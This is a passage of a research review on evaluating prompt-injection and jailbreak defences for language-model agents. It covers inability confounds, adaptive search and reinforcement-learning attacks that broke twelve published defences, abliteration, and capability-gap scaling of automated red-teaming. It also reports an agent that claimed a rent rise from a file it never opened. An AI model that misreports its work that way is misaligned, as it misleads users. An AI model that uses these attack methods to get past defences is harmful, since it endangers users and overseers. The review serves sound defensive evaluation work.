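An agent can also have an attack success rate of 0% because its model cannot carry out the attacks. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo without any defence, and the attack succeeded in none of 240 runs. The model completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one of the tasks it failed, the user asked it to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions. The software required a tool call in a fixed format, but the model wrote a plan in prose. It never opened the file, yet it told the user that the rent would go up by 100.

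In the attacked runs, the model never called a tool that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file. Gemini-2.5-Flash, also undefended, completed 80% of the ordinary tasks in the same benchmark and had an attack success rate of 13.3%, so a working agent could complete the tasks and also carry out some of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues also could not test a defence on Llama, because no attacks had succeeded without one. They tried Meta-SecAlign, the version of the model with extra training against prompt injection, and it again completed 2 of 40 tasks, with an ASR of 0%. They left it out of their comparison of defences, although Nguyen and colleagues had found that this training more than halved the ASR of a Llama model of the same size.

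A defence can disable a capable agent in the same way. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash four defences at once, it too completed 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, at an ASR of 0%. Three of the researchers compared the 38 failures with runs that used fewer defences, and attributed 30 of the failures to interference between the defences. For example, one defence marks untrusted text by adding characters to it. In a separate test, this changed a file's number, so the agent could no longer open the file. With injections written for this combination of defences, the ASR rose to 8.0%, compared with 14.0% for the same injections and no defence.

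A test's rules can also make an incapable model look secure. *Heads of Security* (2026) ended any run that exceeded 12,288 tokens and counted both the user's task and the attacker's as failed, so an agent that rambles would look safer. The paper partly addressed this by excluding AgentDojo tasks that could exceed the limit on the undefended model.

### Separating inability from resistance

The easiest remedy is to report baseline utility next to the ASR. If a model completes only 2 of 40 tasks without an attack, an ASR of 0% is not evidence of resistance. But baseline utility is only a rough guide. TRAP's figure for Maverick rests on 18 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 45%. The choice of tasks affects utility even more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 2% of the harder web tasks but, even under attack, 56% of WASP's deliberately easy user tasks.

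Dividing the ASR by baseline utility is not a reliable way to estimate P(hijacked), because it assumes that ordinary and malicious tasks are equally hard. For Maverick it gives 17/22, or 77%, the highest of the six models in TRAP. But the attacker in TRAP needs only one click, which a model may manage even if it fails at most longer tasks, so the true P(hijacked) could be far lower. For Claude in WASP, dividing the end-to-end ASR by 2% gives an impossible 300%, and dividing it by 56% gives 11%. Neither matches the intermediate ASR of 58.3%.

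Giving the agent the attackers' tasks openly, as AgentDojo allows, provides a better estimate of its ability. Suppose the weak agent from the example above completes 20% of these tasks when asked. Dividing its ASR of 16% by 20% gives the correct hijacking rate of 80%, because both percentages now cover the same tasks.

This test can underestimate or overestimate a hijacked agent's ability to carry out the attacker's task. A model with safety training may refuse a plainly malicious request, such as emailing the user's security code to a stranger, and the refusal would look like inability. The evaluator can avoid some of these refusals by making the request innocent, such as asking the agent to send the code to the user's own second address. But a hijacked agent starts the attacker's task in the middle of other work, with more text to keep track of, so it may do worse than it did when the user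 asked.

Evaluators can also count the first wrong action instead of the finished attack, as the intermediate ASR does. Korgul and colleagues chose a single click as their criterion because, when an agent starts a malicious task and does not finish it, it is hard to tell whether the agent refused or was incapable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion from the user's task in WASP as a successful attack, and reports none with PRUDENTIA, a defence that hides untrusted text from the agent until the agent asks for it. An end-to-end ASR of zero would have been much weaker evidence for the defence, since GPT-4o-mini also scored zero in WASP although injections hijacked it in more than half of the cases.

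However, an early count overstates the harm, because some agents return to the user's task after one wrong step. It can also be hard to tell which actions are wrong. Chen and colleagues counted every attacked run in which the agent either fulfilled the attacker's goal or called any tool that can change something. This came to 53.9% for the undefended Gemini, four times its ASR, but it includes runs where the agent sent messages or changed files as the user had asked.

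Nor does an early count help if the agent never reads the injection. One of WASP's user tasks is to comment on a bug report, which the agent can do without reading the description that contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces it with a task in which the right comment depends on the description. With exposure included, the decomposition has three factors:

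P(success) = P(reads the injection) × P(hijacked, given read) × P(completes, given hijacked).

The most informative remedy, and the most laborious, is to label the stage at which each failed attack went wrong. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) suggests checking whether the run achieved the attacker's goal, whether it still completed the user's task, and whether it remained coherent. The coherence check would identify the agents that looped without making progress.

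*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on five web agents, which are programs that let a language model operate a browser. All five used GPT-4o. The attacks put bait on a web page, such as a pop-up that demanded identity verification, and each agent faced 500 test cases. The paper labelled 824 failed attacks by cause. In 72.4% of them, the model refused. Most of the other attacks failed because the agent was not capable enough. It repeated useless actions until time ran out, clicked on things that did not respond, or picked the wrong element of the page.

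Browser Use had a lower ASR than LiteWebAgent, 66.6% against 72.0%, because 45 of its attacked runs timed out, compared with 2 for LiteWebAgent. The model refused less often in Browser Use, 108 times against 120. If we leave out the failures due to inability and divide successes by successes plus refusals, both programs come to about 75%.

Wu, Hong and colleagues then moved some of the attacks to copies of real websites, where the attack success rate was 12.4% lower. The logs showed agents going to the wrong site or, in LiteWebAgent's case, crashing on pages that contained a pound sign. When agents avoided such failures, the attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

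Inability can play a much smaller role when the models are newer and the attacker's tasks are easier. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) attacked email agents built on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their emails imitated technical notices about a fault in the mailbox and presented the attacker's goal, such as forwarding private messages, as the repair. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). The paper sorts the 127 failures as follows.

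| What happened | Failed attacks |
|---|---|
| The model doubted the fault or did not accept the repair | 48 |
| The model refused, or asked the user for confirmation | 28 |
| The model did only part of the task, or used the wrong tool or arguments | 25 |
| The model's behaviour did not meet the criterion for success | 14 |
| A tool or permission was missing, or the software failed | 12 |

If the 25 botched attempts are the only hijacked runs that failed, the agents completed the attacker's task in 353 of 378, or 93%. If the runs in the last two rows were also hijacked, the rate is 87%. The rate for the agents in WASP was never above 27%.

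Labelling a run requires its full record, and some runs remain ambiguous. If an agent times out before it reaches the bait, we cannot tell whether it would have taken it. When a defence is in place, an attack can also fail for unrelated reasons. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, notes that the agent sometimes ignores an injection that the defence lets through.

### Whether inability protects the user

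For a given agent facing given attacks, a failed attack usually does no harm, whatever the reason it failed. A company that wants to know how often its present agent will send money to a thief can therefore use the end-to-end ASR as it stands. Even then, a hijacked agent has often abandoned the user's task, and an attack that half succeeds can do harm. For example, the user of the AgentDojo travel agent might still have ended up with a booking for the most expensive hotel in Paris.

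Attackers can also make the task easier for the agent. One of the six types of injection that Chen and colleagues used names the tool to call and supplies the arguments, so the agent does not have to work out the steps. An agent that fails at a vaguely worded task may succeed when given these details.

The protection also disappears when the developer switches to a better model or gives the same model better tools. Suppose injections hijacked an agent as often as they hijacked Claude Sonnet 3.5 in WASP, but the agent completed the attackers' tasks as reliably as the email agents did. Its ASR would be above 50%, compared with the 6.0% that Evtimov and colleagues measured.

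## Defences that looked strong because the attack was weak

An attack can also fail on a capable agent because the attack is weak. The agent reads the injection and could carry it out but ignores it, although a different wording would have worked. If the agent has a defence, the evaluator may wrongly credit the defence with stopping the attack.

A claim of robustness covers every permitted attack, but an evaluator who tries three attacks learns only how often the best of those three succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that one working attack is enough to refute the claim, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

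Adding more test cases does not make up for a weak attack. Suppose a fixed injection fails in all 80 cases of a test. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0% to about 5%, but that interval applies only to that injection. A different injection may succeed in most of the same 80 cases.

### The history in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem first. In their setting, an attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. The standard attack uses the classifier's gradients to find the change.

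*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had all argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. Some cleaned up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Changes that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Since a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, the new attack ran the full defence but computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged. This and similar adjustments broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks throughout training and teaches the classifier to resist them, held up better. One such classifier still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, in line with its designers' claims.

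By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences and broke them all. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had set the attack to maximise a score that did not track success, so even finding the highest possible score would not have broken the defence. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers.

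### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that language-model defences were being tested against weak attacks. Most papers used a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a generic method such as GCG with little compute. The researchers took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them with methods they had tuned and scaled up.

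The defences fall into four classes. Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a computer search has optimised against jailbreaks. Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs for attacks. Defences in the fourth class (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

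All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used only on RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model proposed a text, saw the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per case, training adjusted the attacker model's parameters to make high-scoring proposals more likely.
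- The search attack kept a pool of injections. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a selection of them, a critic model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the best went back into the pool. Each case allowed up to 800 queries.
- The human attack was an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's actions as it dealt with their injection.

| Class | Defence | Automated attack | Result |
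|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | search | ASR above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | search | ASR above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | reinforcement learning; gradient | ASR 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | reinforcement learning | ASR 100% |
| Training | StruQ | reinforcement learning | ASR 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | search | ASR 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | search | ASR about 90% |
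| Filter | PromptGuard | search | ASR 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | search | ASR 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | search | ASR about 90% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden check | MELON | search | ASR 76%, then 95% |

The figures for the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring, the researchers checked all the successes by hand. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which did not test the defence.

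Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. Without a description of this design, the attacker model's search reached an ASR of 76% on Llama-3.3 70B, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's request. When the researchers described the design to the attacker model, it soon wrote injections that took effect only in that run, and the ASR rose to 95%.

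Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested each one roughly as its designers had. StruQ had to stop a model from printing a fixed phrase, while PIGuard had to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. Attack success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard therefore do not show that PIGuard is better.

The eight defences that faced the search attack are easier to compare because they all ran on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. For seven of them, the researchers also varied the underlying model, using two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and two open-weight ones, Llama-3.3 70B and its specially trained version, Meta-SecAlign 70B. In the selected results below, each cell gives the ASR of AgentDojo's standard fixed injection, followed by the ASR of the search.

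| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a defence that did nothing would still have shown a 0% attack success rate in this test. The search succeeded in 75% of the same cases.

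Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo. Its training seems to help a great deal against the fixed injection, with an ASR of 5% compared with 35% for the ordinary Llama model. Against the search, its ASR is 96%, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues measured a large benefit from the same kind of training, but they too used fixed, hand-written injections, so the benefit may not extend to an attacker who adapts.

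The rise in attack success against Spotlighting, from about 1% to above 95%, exaggerates how much protection was lost. The 1% appears only where Spotlighting ran on top of Meta-SecAlign. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama model, the fixed injection already succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting, hardly less than without it.

Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it on every model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this. PIGuard also cut Gemini's baseline utility from 74% to 39%, so it may look strong partly because the agent can do less.

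Human attackers, as a group, did even better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while for every combination at least one participant succeeded. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

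### Later tests with retries and feedback

Many of these attacks needed expert tuning, but much less effort can also expose a weak defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model six rounds to improve each injection and told it only how often each version had succeeded. On agents built on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate (ASR) against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed injection to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. The fixed injection almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence (0.3%). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar rise on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, where static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

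The filters in *AutoDojo* were weakest when the agent had to find out what to do from the material it read, for example when the user asked it to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection can then pass as ordinary data, because the material is supposed to contain tasks. Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time on such requests and 17.3% of the time on requests that specified the action and its details.

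Papers on new defences still report results against static attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method lowered the attack success rate against a Gemma model on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. Its threat model covers static attacks, so the 1.0%, like Meta-SecAlign's 2%, does not show how a model would fare against an adaptive attack.

Jailbreak tests can mislead in the same way if they allow only one try. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji compared defences on two small open-weight models in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026). They sent each of 300 harmful requests once, then let an attacker model, Mistral-7B, make up to ten attempts at each. Their own layered defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model reread its reply in a fresh context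 and withhold the reply if it looks harmful.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, one try | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, one try | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

With ten tries instead of one, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. Only part of this rise reflects lost protection, because attacks also succeeded more often against the undefended models. On Qwen, the layered defence blocked 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the one-try test, but 39% in the ten-try test. On Llama, the share fell only from 82% to 75%. Spotlighting and the safety reminder looked equally good on Llama in the one-try test, but after ten tries Spotlighting had failed nearly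 twice as often.

An attacker with ten tries has more chances and can also learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues separated these effects by repeating the attack on 100 requests to Qwen with the replies hidden, so that the attacker model was told only that each attempt had failed. The attack still succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model, down from 72 with the replies visible, and on 41 against the layered defence, down from 48, so most of the rise in success with ten tries came from the repeated attempts.

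In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), frontier models resisted nearly all one-round attacks but failed more often when the attacker had more rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the target decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the target started afresh each time. After one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. (The paper's ICML 2026 abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Across all three targets, the rate was 3.7% after three rounds, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15, and it was still rising.

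Jain and colleagues then removed the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios but still allowed 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 with its memory. This may be compatible with the Qwen result. The attacker model in the Qwen test knew that its earlier attempts had failed and could try something else, whereas an attacker with no memory may keep making similar attempts. A small model such as Qwen may also fail against almost any new wording, while a frontier model may fail only when the attacker works out what it responds to. If so, a test that adds retries without feedback would underestimate the risk more for a frontier model than for a small one. However, both experiments were small and used different tasks.

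### Attacks of a kind the defenders did not test

A defence can also look strong because its designers tested only one kind of attack. For example, abliteration and prefilling can defeat safeguards that were built to survive fine-tuning. One of these safeguards, TAR, trains the model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks. Another, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Both are designed for an attacker who retrains the model. But the model may already be able to answer the harmful request, in which case the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

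*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested abliteration on versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by fine-tuning defences. On one collection of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate against SEAM from 0% to 96%. TAR resisted better, and the rate rose from 5% to 26% on a different collection.

These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a success if any of them complied. But when they used other requests to choose a single version in advance, the attack still succeeded against SEAM 84% of the time on the first collection. They note that an attacker would probably try such low-effort methods before fine-tuning. A test that includes only fine-tuning therefore omits the more likely attack.

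### Defences that held

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection cannot change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their cases. Their results are therefore no evidence that every type of defence breaks.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and three other defences that limit what the agent may do. One of these, Progent, restricts the agent's tool calls to what the user's request requires. On GPT-4o-mini, their search succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Rewording an injection does not help much if the agent lacks permission for the action. DRIFT, which partly relies on a language model to spot suspicious instructions, was less stable. The attack success rate against it more than doubled, from 2.6% to 6.4%, but stayed low.

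CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of baseline utility on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced utility by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, while Progent reduced utility by at most 7 points on any model. Six rounds of search is a small test, so these low attack success rates are only lower bounds.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that had to keep secrets. An attacker model revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter works against that attacker, but a different attacker might find a form of leak that the filter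 does not check for.

### What it costs to break a defence

Whether anyone can break a defence and what resources that takes are separate questions that need different tests. The distinction matters when a defence is called weak because it fails against an attacker with expert help, hundreds of queries per target and a frontier model to write injections. Few real attackers have all of these, so the label may seem unfair.

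Nasr and colleagues deliberately addressed only whether the defences can be broken, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They accept that a system can be secure solely because breaking it would take too much computation, as is the case with encryption. But a defence that falls after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no comparable protection. A designer who claims that a defence is robust has to show that it withstands an attacker with ample computing power, because the claim implies no limit on the computation used.

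A company deciding whether to install a defence also needs to know how much effort it takes to break. Ma and colleagues say the earlier attacks are hard to repeat or scale because they often needed a person's help, and offer their six-round search as a realistic alternative. Their attacker sees only its successes, which a thief could count from the payments that arrive. The attacker in the 2025 tests also received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see.

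Many defences take little effort to break. When the 2025 search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On Llama, the extra training in Meta-SecAlign raised the median from 14 to 37. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effect of a defence like PIGuard, but they are far below the limit of 800 queries. For jailbreaks, Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per harmful request on one consumer graphics card.

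A defence that someone can always break may still stop most attempts. In one contest task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. Spotlighting showed no such benefit in a task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 43.7% of submissions succeeded with it and 28.8% without it. Each comparison rests on one task, and participants varied in skill and effort.

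The number of attempts can matter as much for a frontier model as for an open-weight one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive injection attacks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one in a hundred would succeed in about 99% of cases, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

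Which of these rates applies depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. An attacker who can send only one email to one user gets one attempt, but an attacker who can run the same agent on his own account can test injections privately and send the victim only one that has already worked.

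## How attack strength depends on the gap between attacker and target

In methods such as TAP, a language model writes the attacks, so success depends on both that model's skill and how hard the target is to persuade. An attacker that succeeds with almost any request against one model may fail against another. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers use attack success rates (ASRs) to compare both the safety of systems and the strength of attacks. If an attacker's ASR is lower against a newer model than an older one, the newer model may be safer against attackers in general, or this attacker may be too weak to test it.

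### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how ASR varies with the abilities of the attacker and target models. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) Their 2026 revision covers over 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. They used four jailbreak methods in which a language model writes the prompts, and took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any try worked.

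Many models refuse to help with jailbreaks, and a refusal would look like a lack of skill at writing attacks. Panfilov and colleagues therefore removed the attacker models' tendency to refuse before the tests.

They found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, the academic test that Nguyen and colleagues also used. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both written as fractions between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

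gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer. On this scale, a step from 0.90 to 0.95 is much larger than one from 0.50 to 0.55, because the first halves the number of wrong answers and the second cuts it by only a tenth. The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model and negative when the target is.

The attack success rate then follows a straight line on the same scale:

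logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

The slope k measures how quickly attack success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At a gap of zero, logit(ASR) is therefore −0.79, or an ASR of 31%. To reach 50%, the attacker must be somewhat more capable than its target, with a gap of about 0.46 (0.79 / 1.73).

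An attacker with a score of 0.62 has a logit of 0.49. If the target has a score of 0.45, its logit is −0.20 and the gap is 0.69. The logit of the attack success rate (ASR) is then 1.73 × 0.69 − 0.79 = 0.40, which gives an ASR of about 60%. If the target has a score of 0.85, its logit is 1.73 and the gap is −1.24, so logit(ASR) is about −2.94 and the ASR is about 5%. Both results are for targets with no added defence.

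### One attacker against a series of better targets

Suppose an evaluator uses this same attacker for years to test each new model. The second column below gives the ASR that the median fit predicts, and the third gives the score an attacker would need to keep the ASR at 60%.

| Target's score | ASR of an attacker at 0.62 | Attacker's score needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 43% | 0.71 |
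| 0.65 | 27% | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 0.85 | 5% | 0.92 |

An attacker that improved along with the newer models would have found them just as vulnerable as the older ones, though someone who saw only the second column might conclude that they had become much safer. To keep a test equally demanding, the evaluator has to upgrade the attacker along with the target.

The problem is worse when the evaluator wants to test a defence. If the attacker succeeds only 5% of the time without the defence, the defence has little to prevent. In a test with 50 requests, a defence that does nothing would allow two or three successful attacks on average and would have about an 8% chance of allowing none, so the evaluator could hardly tell it from a perfect one. Results from small open-weight targets can mislead in the opposite direction, because an attacker model that easily breaks a target at 0.45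 may seem strong enough for any purpose.

According to the table, an evaluator testing a target at 0.85 needs an attacker at 0.92. When the target is the most capable model available, no more capable attacker exists. The best attacker the evaluator can choose is then about as capable as the target, and the median fit predicts 31% for that pairing. Exceeding that requires more computation, special training, human help or a different kind of attack.

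### What determines the target's side of the gap

The formula treats the target's general ability as if it were a form of resistance, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about attackers. For a single target, t never changes, so the formula can be rearranged as

logit(ASR) = k × logit(a) + [b − k × logit(t)].

The part in square brackets is one constant, so tests on one target can show that better attackers succeed more often, but not how success depends on the target's ability. An evaluator who entered the wrong score for the target would get a line that fits equally well, with a different b. Only a comparison between targets can show the effect of t, and targets differ in much besides their scores.

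The early Llama models were far more robust than the capability gap predicted, so a target can be weak at academic questions and still hard to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues noted the same of Llama 2 7B Chat. In the formula, a robust target has a lower b. Lowering b from −0.79 to −2.79 for the target at 0.45 would reduce the attacker's ASR from 60% to 17%, with the same capability gap.

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation between capability and resistance does not show that capability causes resistance. Making a model better at mathematics without further safety training might not make it any harder to jailbreak. The 5% prediction is for a typical target at 0.85 in the data, and a capable model with little refusal training could be much easier to break. One such model is DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful replies to most requests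 in repeated tries without any jailbreak.

The relation is even weaker for prompt injections. *INFUSE* tested every target with the same fixed injections and found that differences in MMLU-Pro score explained little of the variation in attack success rate, perhaps because more capable agents are also better at carrying out the attacker's task.

### MMLU-Pro as a measure of attacking skill

The attacker's MMLU-Pro score is also only a rough proxy for its ability to persuade another model. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlates with high scores on the benchmark's social-science parts, and they urge developers to measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate. A model could gain many points on the physics and engineering questions without becoming any more persuasive, and its capability gap would still grow.

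The logit scale makes the formula sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the test. At the median slope, raising a target's score from 0.50 to 0.53 lowers the odds of a successful attack by about 19%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.93 lowers them by about half. Yet at that level, a three-point difference may come from prompt wording or mistakes in the answer key. The formula is therefore least precise for frontier models, where it would be most useful.

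*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (May 2026) gives mixed support for the general trend. Attacker models tried to argue other models out of their refusals in five-turn conversations on topics such as creationism, climate denial and opposition to vaccines. An older attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded 10% of the time on average. Three attackers from the newer Qwen3.5 family succeeded 27% to 28% of the time, although they ranged from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. Claude Opus did better than all of them on four topics, but no attacker succeeded on Holocaust denial or on claims about race and IQ.

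The flat result within the Qwen3.5 family is hard to reconcile with a steep slope. If the smallest of the three models scored a plausible 0.70 on MMLU-Pro and the largest 0.85, the median fit would predict a rise from 27% to about 63%. The contrast between the models is smaller than their parameter counts suggest, because the largest uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. The paper concludes that attacking strength comes from a model's capability and not from special training for attacks. Opus succeeded without such training, so it is not always necessary. But Opus also belongs to a different model family from Qwen, so its lead could also reflect how Anthropic trained it to converse.

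Every attacker failed on the same two topics, which suggests that the curve does not apply equally to every request. A model may have been trained so thoroughly on a few subjects that a better argument makes no difference, at least within five turns. An average over many requests would hide this, so an evaluator who extrapolated from it would expect a stronger attacker to succeed on requests where it would still fail.

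*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B to jailbreak other models through conversation. Their overall success rate was higher, at 97.14%, according to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated). This fits the finding that capable models make good attackers. It is weak evidence about the effect of the gap, because one overall figure does not show whether success fell as the targets became more capable.

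### More computation and other kinds of access

An attacker can also make up for a lack of ability with more attempts. The 5% success rate in the worked example allows up to 25 tries per request. If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, 250 tries would raise the rate to about 40%, though the real increase would probably be smaller.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that spending more computation on an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against models with adversarial training. In all the models they studied, increases in attack computation outpaced the gains from adversarial training, although they think larger models with such training might favour the defender in the long run. The capability gap does not account for attack computation, so two tests with the same pair of models can give very different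 success rates.

Attack strength also depends on how the attacker uses its queries. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model at OpenAI a tool for testing attacks on the target. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage of revising grew with the number of queries.

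The formula does not apply to GCG and prefill attacks, because neither needs an attacker model to produce an argument. Panfilov's results cover only attacks that work through language, so a negative capability gap does not protect an open-weight model from an attacker who has its parameters.

### Small attackers with special training

Training can make a model much better at attacks without making it larger. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning made the open-weight model Qwen3-8B consistently better at attacks. The improvement extended to goals not included in the training, and it remained when a different scoring method replaced the judge model used in training. But the original model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more diverse than those of the trained versions, so an evaluator who uses only a trained attacker may miss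 some weaknesses. The survey also describes attackers with only one billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models.

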